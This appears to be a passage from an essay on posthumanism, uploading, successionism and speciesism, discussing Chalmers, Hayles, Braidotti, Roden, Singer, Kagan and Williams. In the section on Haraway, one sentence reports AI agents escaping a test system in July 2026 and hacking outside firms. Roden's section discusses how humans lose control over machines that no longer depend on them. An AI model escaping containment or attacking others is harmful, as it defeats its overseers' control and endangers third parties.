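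Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive teleportation or uploading. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey in which 38 per cent of professional philosophers leaned towards calling teleportation survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. When the survey's organisers asked about uploading in 2020, about 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent death. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate to undergo an upload that destroyed his brain.

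### A copy made after death

For people who dislike surgery, Moravec suggests a computer you wear like glasses. It watches you for most of your life, learns to predict what you will do and eventually fools your friends on the phone. When you die, someone installs it in a robot body and it takes over your responsibilities.

This is a much worse option than the operation. The surgeon's program does what your neurons did, while the mimic only has to produce the same behaviour, perhaps by different means, so Chalmers's argument about consciousness doesn't apply to it. Moravec's theory may not apply either, because he identifies a person with both the pattern and the process in the head, and that process may not be running in the glasses.

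A brain frozen soon enough might preserve far more. Chalmers thinks reviving it would be like waking a patient from a long coma, whereas scanning it and running the scan raises all the earlier doubts about copies. He also considers a superintelligent AI that reconstructs people from brain scans, videos, letters and the memories of friends. It might build something close to a working copy of Einstein. Whether that copy would be Einstein himself is as uncertain as it is for other copies, and the poorer the records, the more the AI would have to invent. Chalmers says his own strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him to prove him wrong.

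### An AI trained on human writing

The AI researcher who told Vox that the human spirit would live on in AI was relying on an even weaker form of continuity. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people and can imitate many of them, but it isn't trained to preserve any one person's memories, plans and character together. A person's emails may have slightly changed some of the model's numbers. If that were enough for survival, anyone whose writing is kept in a library would survive too.

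Parfit argues that psychological continuity matters, rather than identity. This doesn't mean that any worthy heir will do, as a successionist might hope, because almost nobody is psychologically continuous with a language model. Schneider notes that people who don't believe in selves could still want to add more superintelligence to the universe. They would need a reason other than their disbelief in selves to think it valuable.

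An AI could still do some of what we hope for from the future. Parfit observes that we want to survive partly so that our ambitions succeed, and a machine might finish our science or look after what we loved. These would be good things to leave behind, and a dying person hopes for the same from an heir, but they are not a way of surviving.

### Too much of a good thing

Although enhancement seems to avoid these problems because nobody makes a copy, a long series of improvements can also produce someone very different from the person who began it. In 1785 Thomas Reid imagined a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but not being flogged as a boy, although the officer remembered the flogging. If memory makes us who we are, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy. Schneider uses the story against the pattern view. Its defenders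 usually answer that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make the general and the boy the same person.

It may be too generous to say that a person survives as long as a chain of overlapping memories connects her to what she becomes. Schneider describes someone who buys a memory implant in the 2020s, is posthuman by 2060 and is a superintelligence by 2600, when she no longer differs in any important way from a machine that was never human. Such a chain could connect the human to the superintelligence even if the superintelligence remembered nothing of the human and cared about nothing she loved. Moravec expected something similar of uploads, which would trade memories until most of what each one remembered had happened to somebody else, and "you" would blur into "larger, communal egos". At that point, transhumanist enhancement is hard to distinguish from the slow, voluntary replacement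 of humans.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which would take our abilities far beyond what is now humanly possible. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and later work, he argues that much of what we value is good from a human point of view. We admire a marathon runner because we know what it is like to have legs and lungs like ours. A posthuman who covered the distance in a minute would be faster but not more admirable, and might find the old struggles and friendships too slow to care about.

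Transhumanists can reply that becoming posthuman is like growing up. A five-year-old can't see the point of adult love or work and would be horrified to learn that she will lose interest in her toys, but we don't wish she could stay five. Bostrom's title, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up," makes the same comparison. The reply is fair, except that children have adults around them who can vouch for adulthood, and no posthuman has yet vouched for being posthuman.

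Agar also offers a wager against uploading. If uploads aren't conscious, anyone who chooses destructive uploading dies. If they are, that person gains only what uploading adds to the long, healthy life that medicine will probably offer by then. Suppose the chance that uploads are unconscious is 10 per cent. Someone who cares only about maximising expected value should upload if life as an upload would be more than about 1.11 times as good as the alternative (1 ÷ 0.9). At 50 per cent, it would have to be more than twice as good. Transhumanists who expect to think a thousand times faster will say that life as an upload would easily exceed both thresholds. The wager therefore works only for those who already agree with Agar that far greater powers wouldn't make life far better.

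### Whether humanity survives

People could survive even if their species did not. If everyone successfully uploaded their minds, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nobody would have died. Whether humanity would also be extinct depends on the meaning of "humanity", a word that writers on the subject use in at least three ways.

For most people, humanity is *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. The definitions give different answers about futures in which the last biological human has gone:

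| What remains | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Descendants of comparable moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious uploads of everyone | Extinct | Survives | Survives |
| Conscious machines that people built | Extinct | Survives | Survives, if the machines count as descendants |
| Intelligent machines with no consciousness | Extinct | Survives | Extinct, if moral status requires consciousness |

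Bostrom would object to the last of these futures. He also counts the permanent loss of most of the good that intelligent life could achieve as an existential catastrophe, so a universe of intelligent machines without conscious experience could be one even if "humanity" had survived.

Two people could sign the same petition against human extinction and mean different things by "human". Suppose a company announces that it will build conscious machines to take over the Earth after the last humans have gone. One signer means *Homo sapiens* and thinks this is what she signed against. The other uses Greaves and MacAskill's definition and thinks that humanity will continue. He may still be appalled if the machines kill people, because mass murder is terrible whether or not the machines count as human, but he may see nothing to prevent if the last humans have no children.

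Truthdig's essay calls the broad definitions a "sneaky move" that lets transhumanists appear to defend our species while working to replace it. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who wants to prevent human extinction but writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". It also argues that Elon Musk, who says he sides with the humanists against the extinctionists, disagrees with Larry Page only about what should replace us, since Musk's company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI.

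The essay is right that the term "human extinction" hides a real disagreement, and anyone who campaigns against it should say which kind they mean. But Greaves and MacAskill do state their definition, and Ord writes about "us being transformed", which is different from wanting us gone. The essay only gets from one to the other by supposing that posthumans would have no reason to keep an inferior species around. It also doesn't address the difference between merging with machines and being replaced by them.

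Under the narrow definition, humanity would be extinct if our descendants evolved into a new species over a million years, with every generation loving and raising the next, yet few people would call that a tragedy. Parfit says that once we know what all the people in a nation did, there is no further fact about what the nation did. Likewise, once we know who died, who agreed to it, and what the survivors remember and care about, asking whether they are really "humanity" adds nothing, so a definition can't make replacement acceptable or wrong.

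### The charge of eugenics

In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that transhumanism and six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, inherit the eugenic project of breeding better people. They argue the same of the race to build human-level AI. TESCREAL is an acronym for the seven movements.

Gebru and Torres point out that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. They also think some eugenic ideas have lasted, above all the ranking of people by intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among possible threats to humanity's future. He meant that less intellectually able people might have more children, though he doubted this would have time to matter. Gebru and Torres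 also ask who gets to design the utopia and who bears the burden in the meantime.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that the label lumps together people who disagree. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Brennan grants that the movements' debates share some assumptions, including that human minds aren't special and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan also defends technology against Torres's calls to halt innovation, pointing out that premature babies and people on ventilators would die without it. But Brennan doesn't address the charge of eugenics, and this defense doesn't answer it, since someone can be grateful for ventilators and still object to ranking people by intelligence.

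*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies more directly that transhumanists want enhancements to be widely available and want individuals to decide which to use on themselves. The worst eugenic programmes were coercive, with governments sterilising people they judged unfit. A movement's origins also don't settle whether its present aims are good. These points strongly support letting adults improve their own memory. They are weaker when parents choose for their children-to-be, because the children have no say, though Bostrom thinks parents should normally have the right to make such choices. And if most parents select for intelligence, others may feel they have little choice but to do the same, even though no official forces them.

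Individual choice can't justify replacing everybody with machines, for the same reason that it couldn't make Sutton's succession voluntary. The charge of ranking people also applies more strongly to replacing humanity, since anyone who does so because humans aren't intelligent enough is ranking the whole species below machines.

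## Posthumanism and the human as measure

Successionists mostly use intelligence as the scale for ranking people below machines. Critical posthumanists object to that scale. They think European philosophers took one sort of person, a rational man who governed himself and owed nothing to anybody, and called him "the human". Everyone else was then ranked by how closely they resembled him.

The school's main writers agree that people think with their bodies, and with tools, other people and other living things. In their view, no human being ever fit this picture of a self-contained mind, separate from the body and set over nature. If they are right, machines have long been part of human thinking, and it is less clear what they would be replacing.

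### The man in the drawing

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), starts from the ancient Greek saying that man is the measure of all things and Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the drawing of a man with outstretched arms inside a circle and a square. The drawing stands for everybody but shows a white, European, able-bodied man. Braidotti calls the human a "normative convention", a standard that people use to sort one another. Being different from this standard came to mean being worth less, which made women, colonised peoples and animals easier to exploit.

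She also cites newspaper figures from 2003 to show how little being human can guarantee. The European Union subsidised its livestock by $803 per cow, while gross national income per person in Ethiopia was $120. The comparison is a bit unfair because the money went to farmers, not cows, but it illustrates how some humans count for much more than others.

Braidotti (2019) later described the posthuman as the meeting of two criticisms. Post-humanism rejects "Man" as the universal measure, and post-anthropocentrism rejects the ranking of species. A person can accept one without the other. Many campaigners for women's rights, for example, eat meat. In *Philosophical Posthumanism*, Ferrando (2019) adds post-dualism, which rejects opposed pairs such as mind and body. This matters for robots because a society could stop ranking men above women and humans above animals and still divide the world into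 masters and servants, with machines in one of the two roles. Ferrando also warns against making posthumanism mainly about technology, because much of the world's population is still trying to survive.

The school's best-known image is the cyborg of Donna Haraway, a feminist historian of science. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991), first published in 1985, she writes that we are all cyborgs, hybrids of machine and organism. She thinks the boundaries between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical have broken down. Haraway calls this an ironic political myth, so she isn't forecasting that people will merge with computers. She wants feminists to stop longing for a lost natural wholeness and to pay attention to people already living with new machines, such as the women in Asia who assemble chips.

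Minsky and Moravec called robots our children. Haraway calls cyborgs the illegitimate children of militarism and capitalism, and observes that such children are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". By the end of the essay she drops the family metaphor and writes that the machine "is us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment". On this view, the machine can't be our heir because it is part of us.

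Haraway adds that we can be responsible for machines and that they do not dominate or threaten us. Her claim about responsibility has held up better. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test system in July 2026, the company was plainly responsible for them, but the firms the agents hacked had good reason to feel threatened.

### How information lost its body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote the school's most direct reply to Moravec in *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999). She recalls that the book began when she was enjoying *Mind Children* and reached the passage where a robot surgeon moves a patient's mind into a computer. Moravec's dream struck her as a nightmare, and she couldn't understand how someone so intelligent could expect a mind to stay the same in an entirely different medium.

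Hayles explains it with a history of how "information lost its body". In the 1940s the engineer Claude Shannon devised a way to measure information by the uncertainty a message removes. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely possibilities carries three (2³ = 8), whether the message arrives by telegraph or by postcard. Shannon deliberately left out what the message means and what carries it, which works well for telephone engineering. But researchers at the Macy conferences of the 1940s and early 1950s used his idea to treat brains and computers as the same sort of thing. Hayles thinks people then slid from measuring information without mentioning its carrier to believing that the carrier makes no difference.

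Turing's test encouraged people to think of intelligence as separate from the body. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room, so their bodies can affect the result only through words. Moravec went further and treated the person as information that could be transferred to a computer.

Moravec presents uploading as a step beyond the human, but Hayles thinks it preserves the most traditional part of the old view of the human. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had traced that view to Hobbes and Locke, who described a person as the owner of himself. Since an owner is separate from what he owns, this person has a body but is not identical to it. The patient in Moravec's account of uploading fits this description, because he chooses to exchange a worn-out body for a better one, remains himself throughout and gains immortality. Hayles concludes that Moravec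 "is not abandoning the autonomous liberal subject" but extending its privileges.

Ignoring the body also had political uses. Philosophers had to leave out bodily differences of sex and race to claim that they were describing a mind common to everyone, and the mind they described tended to resemble their own.

Hayles argues that bodies affect thought at every level, and that intelligent machines don't share the long evolutionary history that produced those bodies. Defenders of uploading have a fairly good reply. They accept that a mind needs matter, but claim it could run on different matter, such as a computer's. If thinking depends on hormones and the gut, engineers could simulate those as well. Moravec wrote in the early 1990s that uploaded minds would almost always have the illusion of a body. People who lose all feeling below the neck also usually remain recognisably themselves, so a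 mind can survive a large change in its body.

Hayles's arguments do not rule out a sufficiently complete simulation. She does show that Moravec assumed his most important claim, that the patient would wake up unchanged, and she plausibly explains why this seemed so natural to him. Her objection is stronger against the AI researcher who told Vox that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on our writing, because those machines receive the words without the bodies that gave people reasons to write them.

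### Cognition from bacteria to AI

Hayles's latest book, *Bacteria to AI* (Hayles, 2025), blames much of the environmental crisis on human arrogance. She argues that people believe they think better than anything else on Earth and conclude that they may use the planet as they like. Her alternative depends on separating cognition from consciousness. She defines cognition as interpreting information in a context where it has meaning. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does this, probably without experiencing anything.

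People act without conscious thought most of the time. Hayles tells Damiani in *When We Became Posthuman* (2025) that nobody has to think about how to sit in a chair or bring a fork to the mouth. Nonconscious processes handle these actions and pass whatever seems important to consciousness. The signals that consciousness ignores die out after about half a second.

N. Katherine Hayles's "integrated cognitive framework" covers humans, other living things and some computers. Each has its own *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a creature experiences it through its senses and abilities. In The Good Robot podcast episode *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she argues that language models create meaning because they learn how words relate to other words. People understand "democracy" in much the same way, since they can't see or touch it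 as they can a tree.

Hayles thinks the models still lack knowledge that comes from having a body. Her example is that an AI can't work out the height of a small stack of coins, which any kindergartner could measure. The example is out of date, since the US Mint publishes the thickness of its coins and a current model can easily calculate that three pennies, a dime and a nickel come to about 7.9 millimetres. But the child would use a ruler, so she may still be right that the two know the world in different ways.

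Hayles calls a group of humans, other organisms and machines that exchange and interpret information a "cognitive assemblage". She tells Damiani that even within the body, nonhuman cells outnumber human ones by about ten to one. Biologists revised that old estimate in 2016 to roughly one to one, which still means tens of trillions of bacteria. Hayles does not conclude that individuals are an illusion. When Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, her bacteria die too, but she alone makes the decision.

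### Partners or heirs

The best example of shared thinking in Hayles's 1999 book comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on ocean-going ships. When the steering on a navy vessel suddenly failed, the navigators had to calculate its position with charts and pocket calculators. They settled into a division of labor before any of them understood it. Because the crew and their instruments solved the problem together, it would be odd to ask whether the chart was the navigator's successor.

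Critical posthumanists see robots and people as parts of mixed systems. A warehouse robot, its programmers and the people who work beside it, for example, each affect what the others can do. Braidotti calls one version of this relationship "becoming-machine", meaning that we take pleasure in our connections with machines without valuing them only for their efficiency. She also rejects the idea that evolution moves in a line towards a goal.

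Placing machines above humans preserves the hierarchy and changes only who is at the top. Hayles criticises people for thinking that superior cognition entitles them to exploit everything beneath them. Anyone who rejects that principle for humans has no reason to accept it for robots.

But calling robots partners doesn't settle who makes the decisions. In 1999 Hayles described programs that learned how a person sorted email and gradually took over the job. Programs could take over every job on the ship in the same way, until it sailed without a crew. Weizenbaum had argued that people must keep certain judgements for themselves even if machines become good at them. Hayles answered that conscious control had always been mostly an illusion. That may be true of someone lifting a fork, but it doesn't tell us who should be able to overrule a machine, and people can still lose control that was only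 ever partial.

Hayles is also less optimistic about partnership between humans and AI than her term for it, "technosymbiosis", suggests. She points out that symbiosis in biology includes parasitism. In a short account of the book, *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI* (2025), she discusses the environmentalist James Lovelock's hope that machines running on code they wrote themselves would still want human help in keeping the Earth cool. She calls this hope "wistful" and thinks it far more likely that the machines would try to exterminate us as soon as possible. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that humans and AI now depend on each other, because machines that needed people would have a reason to keep them. Both views can be true only if the machines might one day stop needing people.

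### Roden's disconnection thesis

David Roden built his speculative posthumanism around the possibility that such a dependence could end. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013), he prefers to define the "humanity" that posthumans would come after as membership of a network, rather than as an essence, such as reason, that all humans have and no posthuman would. Biological humans are the "narrow human". The "wide human" also includes their tools, domestic animals, languages, cities and institutions because, as Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures* explains, people are inseparable from the technology around them.

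Anything this network produces, by birth or manufacture, is a wide descendant of humans. The disconnection thesis holds that a wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical change takes it out of the network, so that it acts independently. Its own descendants outside the network are posthuman too. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2011) deliberately writes of "alteration" rather than enhancement, so the thesis doesn't assume that posthumans would be better than we are.

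A factory robot exists because a car company wants its doors welded. If the company closes, nobody repairs the robot and it becomes scrap. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, counts a robot as wide human as long as it depends on such functions to exist, so the factory robot clearly qualifies. Making it vastly more intelligent wouldn't by itself change this.

Suppose a mining company sends robots to an asteroid, where they dig up metal, generate power and build their own spare parts. As long as they trade platinum for computer chips from the company, they belong to the human network. If they learn to make chips and carry on after the trade stops, they have disconnected. The boundary is blurred, because a colony that needed one delivery every fifty years would already be nearly independent. Roden requires posthumans to be agents but not to be admirable, so the robots could qualify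 whether they wrote poetry or cared only about copper.

An uploaded person may not be posthuman on this view. An uploaded woman might live on a rented server, vote and phone her children every Sunday. Many writers would call her posthuman because she has no biological body and may think a thousand times faster than her children do. But she depends on other people to keep the server running, and they treat her as a voter and a mother, so she is still part of the wide human. If she moved to the asteroid and stopped needing anyone on Earth, she could become posthuman without becoming more intelligent.

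These cases show that disconnection is different from succession. The colony might fly away and leave humanity in charge of the Earth, in which case posthumans would exist but would not have succeeded us. AI systems might also succeed us without becoming posthuman in Roden's sense, if they made every important decision but still relied on human power stations and customers. Roden's thesis is most useful for identifying the point at which people lose one kind of influence, the ability to control a machine by cutting off its supplies or refusing to pay for its services.

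### Judging beings that don't exist yet

Roden thinks we can't judge posthumans before they exist. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) says they might be too different from us to understand in human terms. IEET gives the example of a hive mind, which could do away with many features of society that we value. It is hard to say what consent or privacy would mean to a being with no separate individuals in it. In *Posthuman Life*, Roden concludes that we would have to make posthumans or become posthuman ourselves to find out what they are like.

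If we can't tell whether posthumans would be good or bad, we seem to have no reason either to build them or to refuse. Building them would also be a dangerous experiment, since disconnected beings by definition no longer depend on the experimenters. Roden can reply that people could proceed slowly and study machines that are still part of the human network, and that refusing to build posthumans is also a choice made in ignorance.

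But we can know a good deal about our own lives without knowing what posthuman lives would be like. A tenant facing eviction doesn't have to understand the next occupant's values to know what he stands to lose. People can also ask, without that knowledge, whether anyone agreed to the change and whether they could reverse it. If Roden is right, successionists have a bigger problem than their opponents, because they need to claim that the successors' lives would be good enough to justify what happens to us.

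### Human rights without Man

If "the human" is only a convention, human rights may have nothing to rest on. Critical posthumanists usually reply that the old foundation didn't protect people very well. The website Critical Posthumanism notes that humanists proclaimed universal equality while slavery and the violent seizure of Native American land continued. But abolitionists said that slavery was wrong because slaves were human beings like their masters. The complaint that humanists left people out makes sense only if those people should have been included.

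Braidotti concedes much of this. She admits that anti-humanists often end up defending humanist ideals, her favourite being freedom, and that she can't cleanly separate the good parts of humanism from the bad. But rights don't have to depend on the idea of a self-contained rational mind. Torture is wrong largely because prisoners have bodies that other people can hurt, and this reason applies equally to babies, who aren't rational.

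A harder problem is what to do when interests conflict. In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, Susen (2022) writes that Braidotti wants to replace human exceptionalism with "species egalitarianism". But if a village and a data centre both need the same river, treating everything in the network as equal doesn't settle who should get the water. Braidotti expects new norms to come out of collective experiments, but that gives the village little help until those norms exist.

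Hayles has moved back towards humanism. She told Damiani that wage labour was a real improvement on serfdom, and that she wants to keep the valuable parts of the liberal tradition. She told The Good Robot that it is silly to deny that humans have distinct abilities, since no other species can write a symphony or construct a mathematical proof. Machines now construct proofs too, so abilities like these are a risky basis for anyone's rights.

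The critic Adam Kirsch worries about where such ideas lead. His book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) discusses two groups that otherwise agree on little. Radical environmentalists whom he calls "Anthropocene antihumanists" think nature would be better off without us, while transhumanists want something better to replace us. Kirsch argues that both groups look forward to a world without human beings and appeal to people who want a cause worth a great sacrifice.

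*Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a critical review in The New Atlantis, argues that Kirsch describes this revolt well but then surrenders to it, hoping in the end only that we aren't born into the last generation. The reviewer grants that our species will probably die out someday, but replies that individual people will certainly die too, and we don't think this justifies killing them. He also doubts that transhumanists are asking for sacrifice, since Kurzweil promises immortality and unheard-of sexual pleasure.

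Critical posthumanists fit Kirsch's description less well than their slogans suggest. Near the beginning of *The Posthuman*, Braidotti discusses a Finnish teenager who killed eight people at a school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". She uses the case to insist that anti-humanism is not hatred of people. She also calls talk of extinction "downright silly", given that there are nearly eight billion of us. This is a poor argument, since a large population is no protection against something that could kill everyone. But her distinction between anti-humanism and hatred of people holds. When astronomers showed that the Earth isn't the centre of the solar system, nobody concluded that it was dispensable. Anyone who moves from "humans are not the measure of all things" to "humans may go" has to show that the world would be better without them,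 and that requires some other measure.

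## Human exceptionalism and loyalty to one's own species

People who want humanity to continue may not need to rank humans above other beings. Most parents want their children to live without first comparing them with other people's children. Larry Page of Google and Elon Musk fell out over whether someone can reasonably feel this way about a whole species.

Larry Page and Elon Musk had known each other for more than ten years, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. In *The control key*, Isaacson (2023) describes them arguing at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. Musk said that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct unless people built in safeguards. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, which Page thought sentimental. IBTimes UK's *Larry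 Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relays a New York Times report, instead places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015 and adds that Page called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future.

Musk told the story again in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk traced OpenAI's existence to the insult (Fortune, 2026). This is Musk's account, given in support of his own lawsuit. He also testified that Page stopped speaking to him for good only after he recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI, so their philosophical disagreement may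 not have been the only cause of the rift.

### Four beliefs about humans

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Page's word puts a preference for humans in the same class as racism. Whether that is fair depends on what the preference rests on, and people tend to run four beliefs together:

- Humans have abilities that no other being has.
- Humans have higher moral status, so their interests count for more than the equal interests of other beings.
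- Humans are entitled to rule.
- Humans may favour their own kind.

Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ from all other beings in a way that gives them higher moral standing or a right to rule. The belief usually rests on claims about human abilities. Loyalty to one's own kind doesn't require believing in superior abilities, higher standing or a right to rule. Suppose a father thinks that his daughter isn't the cleverest in her class, that her life isn't worth more than her classmates' lives, and that she has no right to order them about. If the school catches fire, he will still look for her first, and few people would blame him.

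In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, the philosopher François Jaquet mentions what he calls "indexical speciesism", the view that humans have no higher moral status than other beings but owe one another special consideration because they belong to the same species. Intelligent octopuses, if there were any, would owe the same to other octopuses. Jaquet rejects the view, but it is coherent, and unlike a case based on unique human abilities, it doesn't weaken as machines improve.

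Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, tries to avoid this problem by choosing an ability that he thinks machines can never acquire. He argues that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain, fear and love. In his view, only they can fully understand what their actions do to others and therefore develop a lasting ethics. He concludes that humans are "uniquely qualified to be the leaders of the universe".

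Stewart doesn't give enough support for any step of his argument from the human capacity to feel to a human right to lead. Mice have central nervous systems too, and he dates the first such systems to more than 500 million years ago, so feeling can't be what sets humans apart. He asserts that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate a nervous system, which is a prediction about all future engineering. Even if machines never feel anything, it doesn't follow that humans have a right to lead, since the men who ran the slave trade had nervous systems and were not thereby qualified to rule anyone.

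### Singer's charge of prejudice

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition, "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer restates the claim from his book *Animal Liberation* that people commonly ignore or discount the interests of sentient animals merely because they aren't human. He thinks this bias is similar in important respects to those behind racism and sexism.

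He argues that we should give equal consideration to like interests. If so, we should give it to the equal interests of humans and non-humans, and therefore stop discounting the interests of animals. Jaquet explains "equal" with a man named Hugh, who likes Chopin, and a pig named Pete, who likes wallowing in mud. If the music does Hugh as much good as the mud does Pete, their interests are equal, and it would be speciesist to put Hugh's first because he is human.

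Beings whose interests receive equal consideration can still be treated differently. A pig has no interest in hearing Chopin, so people have no duty to provide it with concerts. Young children's interests matter as much as anyone's, but societies don't let them drive, because they would endanger others and have less to gain from driving.

The same reasoning extends to machines. *Arguments Against Speciesism*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses the word "substratist" for someone who discounts a mind because of what it is made of. Jaquet supports a similar conclusion with *The Teacher from Mars*, a story that the philosopher James Rachels used. In it, pupils on Earth torment a teacher who is exactly as intelligent and sensitive as a human and differs only in having another sort of body. If the teacher's body doesn't excuse the pupils, it is hard to see how silicon would excuse us for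 mistreating a machine. What a mind is made of could still matter as evidence of whether it has experiences. If only living tissue can produce consciousness, a machine has no experiences and perhaps no interests to consider. Even then, its moral status would depend on its lack of experiences rather than on its material.

This doesn't settle the argument in Page's favour, though he might have thought it did. Suppose a conscious AI wants to go on running as much as a woman wants to go on living. Under Singer's principle, it would be wrong to delete the AI because it had become inconvenient, and just as wrong to kill the woman to free up electricity for the AI. Her neighbours' interests already count as much as hers, and nobody concludes from this that she must give her house to whichever neighbour would enjoy it most.

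Equal consideration implies that humans should give up their place to machines only if we also assume that we should produce the largest possible total of well-being and that it doesn't matter whose it is. On those assumptions, ten billion happy machines would be a better use of the Earth than eight billion equally happy people. Utilitarians, including Singer, may have to accept this conclusion. But a person can reject the added assumptions and still agree with everything Singer wrote about pigs.

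### Kagan's reply

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, long found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he argues that Singer hasn't shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. As Jaquet reconstructs it, the objection depends on what "like interests" means. If it means interests that make an equal difference to someone's well-being, Singer's principle seems to have exceptions. Kagan imagines two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and one guilty of a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's pain should count for more. If "like interests" means interests that are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle avoids these exceptions but can't refute speciesism, because a speciesist will say that being human is one of the relevant ways.

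Singer chose the first reading and replied that he could explain why we punish the guilty, since punishment deters crime. Jaquet, who opposes speciesism, rightly says that this misses the point, because Kagan claimed that deserved suffering matters less in itself, whether or not punishment deters crime. Jaquet also points out that most people think parents should favour their own children, which doesn't fit the principle either.

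Kagan's positive view favors humans less than one might expect. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a Practical Ethics report of a lecture, gives the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks he matters less because he isn't human. Kagan infers that most of us are "personists" rather than speciesists, because we give higher status to persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings. He extends the view to anyone who *could have been* a person, so that it covers humans with severe cognitive disabilities, and calls the result modal personism.

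This may accurately describe what people believe, and it defends them against Page's insult. But a rational, self-aware AI would have the same status as Superman, so personism gives no reason to prefer humans to it. The phrase "could have been" is also hard to apply. In *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), McMahan distinguishes a person who survives a severe brain injury from an organism that never had the genes to grow a person's brain, and doubts that the second could have been a person. The phrase is even harder to apply to machines, because the computer that runs a company's payroll could perhaps have run a person, yet nobody wants to give the payroll system a higher status than a dog.

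### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death. It begins with the old belief that humans matter to the universe. Renaissance writers thought man was splendid and Luther thought man was wretched, but both assumed that humans had this cosmic significance. Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant in absolute terms. In his view, someone who feels that human life is trivial because the galaxy is so large is applying a standard that doesn't exist.

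The only importance left is importance to someone, and humans are important to us. When firefighters hear that human beings are in a burning building, they go in without asking how rational or self-aware those people are. Williams argues that this need not express a belief in human superiority, although critics assume it must.

Williams also asks why the qualities that Singer and others put in place of "human", such as self-awareness, should matter more than being human does. If the reason is that we happen to prize them, we happen to prize humans too. If the reason is that the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again assumes that some things have absolute importance. A successionist who values intelligence wherever it occurs faces the same question.

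Williams then imagines a series of visitors from space. Hostile aliens who want to destroy us are an easy case, because we would defend ourselves. Benevolent and reasonable aliens are a more awkward one. They have learned from long experience that peaceful societies need managing, and they would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and any cultural peculiarities that got in the way. Finally, Williams supposes that these wise and fair-minded aliens decide we are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A person who has promised to judge everything impartially might have to agree. Williams writes that the only question left at this point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

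The aliens are very like the worthy successor that some people in AI hope to build. The example shows that anyone who accepts impartial arguments without limit has agreed in advance to humanity's removal if the facts turn out a certain way. It doesn't show that loyalty is right. Williams himself says that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty, which has often come with lies and violence, and he grants that critics of speciesism are often right about how we treat animals. His question about which side someone is on is also better addressed to other humans than to the aliens, who already know their side.

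Williams's essay is of limited help with AI because part of his case is that no other creature on Earth can ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. He saw that the arrival of intelligent aliens would change this. Chatbots can already produce an argument for their own rights, sincerely or not, and we would owe an answer to a conscious machine that did so.

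In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and have hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would side with humanity, and explains this by rights to life, liberty and property. On this account, the aliens would be wrong to attack whoever lived here, and it hardly matters that we are human. This is a stronger argument against killing us than loyalty to our species, since the aliens could in principle accept it too. But it gives no reason to object if humans die out because they gradually stop having children, which Alexander seems to find tolerable.

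### Family love

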